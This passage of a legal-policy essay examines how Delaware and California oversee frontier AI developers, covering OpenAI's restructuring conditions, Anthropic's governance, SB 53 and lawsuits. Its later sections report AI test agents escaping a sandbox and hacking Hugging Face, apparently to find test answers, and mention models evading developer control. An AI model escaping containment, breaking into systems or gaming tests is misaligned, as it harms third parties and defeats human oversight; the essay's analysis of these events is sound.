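The United States accepts hardly any human rights duty towards foreigners whom an American AI model might harm. But in October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, acting as the representative of "all of humanity," negotiated safety conditions with OpenAI. She could do this because OpenAI began as a Delaware charity, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit.

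### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The Markup (2025) reported that OpenAI's articles of incorporation "irrevocably" dedicate its assets to that charitable purpose. In 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but capped investors' profits and kept control of the business.

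In 2024 news came out that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and Delaware Attorney General Jennings opened a review on 9 October. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) notes that this was a little unusual for Delaware, which had a reputation for leaving companies and nonprofits alone. In December OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run the business while the nonprofit paid for projects in health care, education and science. Jennings disclosed her review to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's founding purpose, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, welcomed the review but complained that it was late, according to Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*.

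OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its board had decided this after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

In September Jennings and Bonta used their authority over OpenAI's structure to press the company about the safety of ChatGPT. They met its lawyers in Wilmington and then wrote to its board. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that they had "serious concerns" about the product's safety, especially for children and teenagers. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* adds that in the letter the two officials cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides and reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review."

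On 28 October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, meaning she would not go to court to stop the restructuring. Bonta's office had signed a similar agreement the day before. OpenAI had good reason to bargain, since SoftBank, one of its largest investors, had made billions of dollars of investment conditional on the restructuring. Delaware would have found it much harder to influence a developer that wanted nothing from the state.

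The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up owning about a quarter of the business and planned to set aside $25 billion for health and protection against AI misuse.

### How the safety conditions work

Jennings's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) has the fullest published wording. Three of the conditions matter most for public safety.

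The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. However, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring, points out that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the ordinary shares, so a removal it opposed would need about 90% of the remaining votes. The nonprofit would also lose its control if its board chose to give up the Class N shares.

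OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. They may not weigh shareholders' profits against it, as they otherwise would. The charter can set this rule because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter change a board's usual powers.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own tests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the public benefit corporation, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

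Suppose OpenAI has a new model that scores just below the company's threshold for extra biological safeguards. A rival will release a similar model next week, and a month's delay would cost OpenAI $400 million in sales. The directors would have to ignore the shareholders' loss. They could consider that doctors would wait a month longer for a useful tool, since that affects humanity. They might also argue that the lost sales matter to the mission because the money would pay for safety research. If they decided to release the model, the committee could still order a delay.

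If the committee members approved the release because they worried about the company's share price, Jennings could sue them for disloyalty to the mission, but she would probably lose if they had studied the evidence and honestly but wrongly concluded that the model was safe. The conditions therefore impose a duty of effort on the nonprofit's directors, much like due diligence.

Other terms help the attorneys general monitor the company. Under the California agreement, senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and must pay for experts to help review the change. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, but the agreement sets no fines.

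### The first year

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is useful evidence that rules about a company's board can affect the safety of its products, although he did not say how dangerous the delayed models were.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help oversee the business, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee consisted of part-time board members, and every one of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second independent director by late October 2026, and by September OpenAI had not named one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified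 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

The overlap between the boards is a serious weakness. A director who has approved a release at a company meeting is unlikely to object to it when the nonprofit meets. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would keep the foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit also has money at stake. It owns shares and has a right to receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive could favour speed over caution.

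The coalition checked 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with only five. It presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It listed three as potentially breached, including the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions. Outsiders can't settle these questions because neither the contract that gives the committee its powers nor OpenAI's understanding of what counts as a safety decision is public.

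Delaware's attorney general has ways to get this information. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Officials can use such a subpoena to demand evidence before they decide whether anybody has broken the law. The evidence could show whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs and what it did about them.

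### Guarding a purpose or protecting the public

When Jennings announced the conditions, she said that she and Bonta had an "ongoing duty" to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, especially on safety. The legal basis for that duty is charity law, which has a different aim from protecting the public, although her words could be read as acknowledging that a state of incorporation must do so.

If someone leaves money in trust for a nephew and the trustee steals it, the nephew can sue. No particular poor person has a right to money left for the poor of Wilmington, so the attorney general sues on behalf of them all. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents humanity in OpenAI's case because the founders named humanity as the beneficiary. If they had set up OpenAI "to advance computer science," she could have insisted that its money go to computer science, but she would have had little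 basis to ask for a committee that can halt a dangerous model.

In an older case, Delaware's attorney general went to court over who should govern a charity and its money, rather than over whether the missiles made by the charity's company were dangerous. Howard Hughes, the aviation tycoon, had left control of his aircraft company to the charity, a medical research organization incorporated in Delaware. The attorney general went to court after Hughes died in 1976. The court appointed new trustees in 1984, and a year later they sold the company to General Motors.

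Jennings's duty is therefore to guard a charitable purpose, and it protects the public only because that purpose includes public safety. The duty also has a different trigger from the one in the human rights cases. Turkey had to act because it knew that methane might explode, whereas a charity regulator has to ask whether directors are being faithful to their mission, and they could be completely faithful while taking a risk that kills people.

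The duty is broader in one respect than any that American courts or the European Court of Human Rights have recognised, because "all of humanity" includes foreigners, whom Locke left outside the government's trust. But a foreigner can't force Jennings to act. Courts usually let the attorney general decide whether to sue a charity's directors, and rarely let members of the public sue instead. In the California agreement, OpenAI makes nearly all the promises, and Bonta doesn't promise anyone that he will enforce them.

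The power to impose conditions on OpenAI did not depend entirely on where it was incorporated. California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, so California Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained much the same conditions even though the state had not chartered the company. Delaware's main contribution was the corporate law used to put the conditions into effect, including through special shares and a charter rule on safety decisions.

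### Anthropic has no charity above it

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit owns or controls it, so Jennings can't use charity law to supervise its directors. *Not For Private Gain* described the same problem with OpenAI's original plan, under which only shareholders could have acted if the company had grossly disregarded its mission.

Delaware's public benefit statute requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's public benefit, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. That last group includes people who might die in an attack planned with Claude. But under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of those interests, so neither victims nor their families could sue the directors for balancing these interests badly.

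Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. If Anthropic were worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares. For a company listed on a major stock exchange, a $2 million stake is enough, so after a listing, a safety charity with a few million dollars could buy enough shares to sue. It would still probably lose, because the statute protects directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

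Anthropic has tried to fill this gap with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Delaware did not require. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic says that the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but that a large enough majority of shareholders can change them without the trustees' consent.

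| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit | The trust appoints a majority, and shareholders the rest |
| Shareholders' profits in safety decisions | Directors must ignore them | Directors must balance them against other interests |
| Outside check on a release, under the company's own rules | The nonprofit's committee can halt it | The trust can only replace directors |
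| Who can sue over neglect of the public purpose | Large shareholders, and attorneys general through the nonprofit | Large shareholders |

Anthropic's models are about as capable as OpenAI's and could harm people just as badly, so it would be odd if a state's moral duty to reduce the danger depended on whether a developer's founders had once registered a charity. Delaware's legislature could close the gap by amending the statute to require directors of all frontier developers to put safety first and to let the attorney general sue them if they didn't. This could change the duties of the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which California has no clear power to do.

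### Revoking a charter

Delaware has a more drastic remedy against companies of any kind. Under section 284 of its corporation law, the Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's business disputes, "shall have jurisdiction to revoke or forfeit the charter" of a corporation for abuse, misuse or nonuse of its powers. The attorney general "shall proceed for this purpose by complaint."

The first "shall" gives the Court of Chancery the power to revoke charters. The second is better read as requiring an attorney general who wants to revoke a charter to file a complaint in that court, not as requiring action against every company that abuses its charter. In *Castle Rock*, the US Supreme Court did not read "shall arrest" as removing police discretion, and Delaware has no well-known decision that forces an attorney general to seek revocation. The Court of Chancery has also set a high standard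 for granting it. In cases from the 1950s, its judges looked for a sustained course of fraud, immorality or lawbreaking, and suggested that continued serious crimes by a company's agents might qualify.

A single disaster would probably not meet that standard. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy, a Delaware company with a long record of safety violations. Campaigners asked Delaware's attorney general to seek revocation of its charter, but Massey kept it, and a rival bought the company in 2011.

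Revoking a developer's charter would also be a clumsy way to make AI safer. The court could appoint a receiver to wind up the developer and sell its property, including the models, but the buyer might be less careful than the developer was. Engineers could take their knowledge to a new company in Nevada. The threat of revocation might still influence directors, who would lose a valuable business, but only if they believed that an attorney general would carry it out.

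### What Delaware could lose

Delaware earns a great deal from companies that do most of their business elsewhere. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In the 2024 fiscal year, the state collected about $1.3 billion in corporate franchise tax, an annual charge for being a Delaware corporation. This was more than a fifth of the state's general revenue.

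Delaware's franchise tax is capped at $200,000 a year for most corporations and $250,000 for the largest listed ones, so any one developer contributes very little of the total. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all moved their charters elsewhere, Delaware would lose around $1 million a year, apart from what their subsidiaries pay. Even so, a state that considered only its own residents might not risk losing one of these companies over a safety rule. In the earlier example, a rule that halved the risk of an AI disaster was worth about $195,000 a year to Delaware's residents, slightly less than the tax from one company at the lower cap.

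The larger fear is that other companies would follow. If a safety law made Delaware seem unpredictable and franchise tax revenue fell by 10%, the state would lose $130 million a year, or about $125 per resident. Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, a ruling the state's Supreme Court later reversed. Dropbox moved to Nevada in 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a move to Texas that November. These are a handful of companies out of millions, but they are well known, and Delaware's legislators noticed their moves.

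In March 2025, Delaware legislators passed Senate Bill 21, about five weeks after its introduction. The law made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owners, and critics called it a "billionaires' bill," Spotlight Delaware reported. In 2026, law firms paid for advertisements against two progressive challengers for the legislature, one of them running for the seat of a sponsor of the bill, according to News From The States. The state can evidently change its corporate law quickly when companies threaten to leave, but potential victims of an AI attack have no comparable threat to make.

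Delaware's politicians didn't treat the OpenAI conditions as a threat to business. The governor celebrated that OpenAI had always called Delaware its corporate home (Delaware Governor's Office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for keeping the state at the forefront of corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). A reputation for trustworthy governance might attract some companies. But OpenAI's case is weak evidence that developers will accept safety conditions to stay, because a charity can't simply take its assets to another state and escape its regulators. Anthropic's shareholders could approve a move far more easily.

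### Money in the attorney general's race

Delaware's attorney general, who represents humanity in OpenAI's affairs, is elected in a state of about a million people. Kathy Jennings sought a third term in 2026, according to WGMD's *Delaware AG Kathy Jennings Announces Re-Election Campaign*. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, traced a $500,000 campaign supporting her to the Statehouse Fund, which had received $525,000 from Public First Action. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a national group, since February. Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence elections.

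Half a million dollars is a large sum in a Delaware election. Jennings's own campaign had spent or saved about $475,000 since the start of the year, and that of her main challenger in the Democratic primary, Dwayne Bensing, about $125,000. The fund's advertisements highlighted her lawsuits against the Trump administration and apparently did not mention AI. Bensing accused her of "cozying up" to companies she should regulate, and argued that OpenAI's new structure was less safe than the old one. Her campaign manager replied that the fund favoured regulation and probably supported her because she wanted guardrails around AI.

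Both could be right. The Statehouse Fund describes its purpose as promoting AI regulation, so its support isn't an obvious attempt to buy leniency. But Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, and Jennings supervises OpenAI's nonprofit and has no similar authority over Anthropic. Even an official who ignored the money would have trouble proving it.

Another committee supporting Jennings got $246,000 from Michael Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer and friend of hers who has done limited legal work for OpenAI. He told Baker that he had no part in the restructuring talks and that OpenAI had given the committee nothing. None of this shows that anyone bought a decision, but it does show a problem with relying on voters to enforce the duty. Most of the people the duty is supposed to protect can't vote in Delaware, while companies with an interest in how Jennings performs it can pay groups that campaign there.

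### Companies managed by AI

Delaware is also considering a law that would involve it more directly in creating AI risks. Quinn describes a draft bill for a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose legally recognised manager could be an AI agent. Companies would test this structure under state supervision. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

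AI agents can already do much of a manager's work. In an experiment that began in April 2026, an agent called Luna chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco. The bill would change who is legally in charge. If Luna ordered something dangerous today, the human directors of the company that owned the shop would be answerable for allowing it. If an AI agent managed the company, a court would need another way to decide which people had a duty to supervise the agent and who should pay for a failure.

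Other states have an interest in the proposal because a company chartered in Delaware can do business in all of them, and they would have to deal with any harm it caused.

The bill would also strengthen the argument that Delaware owes the public a duty. When the state charters an ordinary company, it mostly files a form and collects a fee. Under the bill, it would authorise an unusual activity that its own law made possible, and its officials would supervise the trials. Delaware's position would then be closer to Turkey's in *Öneryıldız*, where the authorities had set up the rubbish tip and authorised its operation. Delaware's officials would also receive reports that might warn them of danger. But the bill would exempt many of those records from the state's freedom of information law, so an injured person might struggle to find out what the officials had known.

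## California and Washington: state safety law, the suit against OpenAI and federal limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's computers. Delaware, which applies its conditions on OpenAI through the company's board, later served OpenAI with a subpoena. California, where OpenAI does most of its research, sued the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

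Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of some experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no route to the outside. The models found one, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face thinks the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

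According to California's complaint, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions in roughly two and a half days (summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

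The agents got into five customer datasets, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt, so the incident fell far short of mass-casualty harm. But OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents capable of hacking and hadn't noticed. It later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

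### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments, that it knew these models were dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

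California is connected to this conduct because OpenAI works there. Florida's suit relies on ChatGPT's users in Florida, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale. A state that hosts a laboratory can act against dangerous experiments before a product exists, whereas a state with only customers usually has to wait for one. OpenAI also can't easily leave California. During its 2025 restructuring, it promised to stay there, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

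Bonta makes two claims. One is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The classic examples are a blocked highway and a factory that fouls the air of a whole town. Going by the standard jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), he has to prove roughly the following:

1. By acting or failing to act, OpenAI created a harmful condition or allowed one to exist.
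2. The condition affected a substantial number of people at the same time.
3. It would reasonably annoy or disturb an ordinary person.
4. The harm is serious enough to outweigh the social usefulness of what OpenAI was doing.
5. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

California's best-known modern precedent is *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a nuisance case over lead paint in homes. The trial judge had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. The California Court of Appeal largely upheld the finding that they had created a nuisance, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, but it limited the fund to homes built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

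Knowledge should be the easiest part for Bonta to prove, because OpenAI has published warnings about its models' hacking abilities. Those warnings can be good evidence against the company even though they create no duty for officials under *DeShaney*. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

The number of people affected is a harder issue. The agents broke into one company's servers, and a jury might see a wrong done to Hugging Face rather than to the public. Bonta argues that any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. California courts have sometimes treated fear of a dangerous condition as a nuisance, at least where it interferes with people's enjoyment of their property. But they have also called actual damage or injury an essential element. A court would have to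 decide whether the threat of future attacks can be a public nuisance.

Whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of OpenAI's conduct depends on how the court defines that conduct. The usefulness of developing AI could easily outweigh the loss of five datasets, but the only benefit of testing hacking agents without watching them properly is the money and time that OpenAI saved. Bonta has framed the case as being about the testing, and he praises AI's potential in the complaint.

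Critics have long complained that governments use nuisance law to avoid legislating. *Public Nuisance at the Crossroads* (2013) describes how, over decades, public authorities increasingly asked courts rather than legislatures to solve large social problems. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. This objection is weaker against Bonta's claim, which concerns an activity at OpenAI's own premises, much like a claim over a badly kept explosives store.

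### Unfair competition, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta's other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody can show that they relied on the deception. Courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but many weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons for the practice.

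This claim doesn't depend on how many people the attack affected. If OpenAI told the public that it ran dangerous tests under strict control and constant oversight but didn't do so, Bonta could win even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

He is asking for orders that would make OpenAI stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications.

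OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. His claim has some basis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Anthropic, Google and Meta have also admitted that their models got into real companies' systems during tests.

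Pusateri's complaint isn't much of a legal defence, though. A driver can't escape a speeding ticket because everyone else was speeding too, unless the officer chose her for a forbidden reason such as her race. Bonta also has a reason to start with OpenAI, which he says answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts," redacted messages and little else. His office says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it is also monitoring the rest of the industry. Still, the complaint shows how much the public's protection depends on which company one official chooses to sue.

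### What SB 53 requires

The first page of Bonta's complaint cites general laws on nuisance and competition, but California also has a law written for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to be able to shut the models down. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their use.

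SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, wherever they are incorporated. Each developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it has assessed the risks of using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

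A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident above the state's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
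- evading the control of its developer or user

The law lets developers decide how safe their models have to be. Each can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't keep to the thresholds and safeguards it chose. If OpenAI's framework promised continuous monitoring of tests and the company didn't provide it, that could be a violation. But the law also gives developers an unfortunate incentive to promise less, because doing so reduces their risk of a fine.

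SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents hunting for test answers didn't show such a risk. So the state could learn of a fatal accident within days without ever hearing about the 80 warnings that came before it.

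Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that provision. California and New York therefore require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk but do not limit how much of that risk they may create.

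### Whether anyone can make California act

SB 53 places a few duties on California itself. The Office of Emergency Services "shall" review the incident reports that developers send it, but "may" review reports from members of the public. If the office refused to review any of the developers' reports, someone could ask a court to order it to review them.

California makes a public body liable if it neglects a mandatory duty that a law imposed to prevent a particular kind of injury. This rule is an exception to the immunities that would defeat most other claims by Elena, the concertgoer from Sacramento. It could matter to her if the company had sent the office an incident report about its model and nobody had read it. But she would have to convince a court that reviewing a report is mandatory rather than a matter of judgment, and that a review would have prevented the attack. SB 53 doesn't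 give the office the power to stop a company from offering a model, so even a diligent official could only have read the report and warned someone else.

California's constitution says it is "the duty of the Attorney General" to see that the state's laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced," but courts haven't read this as a right for citizens to choose his cases. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), a city asked a court to overrule the attorney general's refusal to permit a lawsuit. The court declined because it would intervene only if the refusal was an extreme and indefensible abuse of discretion. A decision to investigate OpenAI before Anthropic, or to spend the money on nursing home fraud instead, would be far from such an abuse.

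California law can compel some officials to sue, however. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a county's or city's lawyers "shall" bring a nuisance action if the local legislature directs them to. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors could therefore order the city's lawyers to sue a developer for creating a nuisance in San Francisco. The lawyers owe this legal duty to the supervisors, and residents who want the supervisors to give the order can only write to them and vote.

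*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from Bonta's office, argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, and the complaint places the responsibility on the developers. Bonta is using a power to sue and doesn't suggest that California owes anyone the suit. If voters replaced him with someone who dropped the case, no member of the public could sue to have it reinstated.

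### Public Citizen asks a court instead

On 12 November, four days before Bonta's suit, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face attack, then describes other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped".

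Much of the plaintiffs' case relies on the companies' own statements. For example, they cite an investment filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning supports one premise of the argument about limited liability, that a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to mention every risk they can think of.

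The nonprofits sued only under the Unfair Competition Law. In a nuisance case, a private plaintiff generally has to show a different kind of harm from the public's, and a danger to everyone hardly fits that requirement. But the Unfair Competition Law also limits private plaintiffs, who since 2004 have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

The California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* helps them. A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it thought harmful. The court held that an organisation could count this as a loss if the practice threatened its mission and the work wasn't just preparation for a lawsuit. A charity that had moved staff from other projects to deal with uncontrolled AI agents could make the same argument. A charity that was founded to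 fight AI companies, and had continued to do so, would find it harder to show a loss.

Even if the plaintiffs clear this hurdle, a judge may be reluctant to decide how fast five companies may develop AI. California courts can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to set complicated economic policy. An appeals court did so in 2001 over how a health insurer paid for care, which is a much smaller question. A court could more easily grant and enforce a narrower order, such as one against testing hacking agents on computers with internet access.

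The plaintiffs can't collect penalties under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. They might still ask for an injunction by arguing that violating SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. In 2013 the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to sue a bank for breaking a federal statute, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under the statute itself. The companies would reply that California's legislature wanted one official to enforce SB 53.

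Suing gets the plaintiffs a ruling, which they couldn't have got from Bonta. An attorney general can ignore a letter, but a judge has to rule on a properly filed case, even if only to dismiss it. The ruling would also bear on Sunstein and Vermeule's point about the homeowner and the factory, because a court that rejected the claim on its merits would be deciding that, under California's current law, the public has to bear the risk.

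### States that did not charter OpenAI

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their separate suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Florida had already sued in June on ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

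None of these nine states chartered OpenAI or hosts its headquarters, so a state can evidently act without either link. The eight October suits mostly allege that ChatGPT deceives or harms its users, especially children, rather than that it might contribute to a mass killing. State officials find it easier to sue over injuries residents have already suffered, so they are least likely to pursue the risk of a rare disaster.

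### Federal attempts to displace state law

The federal government can stop states from regulating AI, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a budget bill, to suspend most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July, and an attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence bill failed that December.

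In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold certain broadband funds from the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override many state rules. As of early December, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so without such a ban the administration has to persuade judges or put financial pressure on the states.

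The constitutional argument against state AI laws is that they interfere with commerce between states, which is for Congress to regulate. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. SB 53 would be easier to defend, since many of the developers it covers work in California.

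Elon Musk's X.AI asked a federal judge to suspend a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge refused in March 2026 because the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The decision wasn't final, and the law isn't about safety. But SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law, so a developer challenging it would need better evidence of harm than X.AI offered.

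A federal ban on state AI laws might not end the suits against OpenAI. The moratorium the House passed in 2025 would still have allowed state laws that treat AI like other products. A similar ban could therefore block SB 53 but not a nuisance or consumer protection claim, and states would have to rely on suing after something went wrong.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

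Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block models but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable if their models did something unintended that harmed third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

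These proposals would give the federal government much more power over AI. As with the licensing law imagined for Elena, whether they also created a duty that injured people could enforce would depend on whether officials "may" or "shall" act. The most obvious place for a "shall" is the MONITOR Act's approval system, which could forbid approval of a model until the regulator has the results of particular tests. Legislators would have to specify those tests, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.
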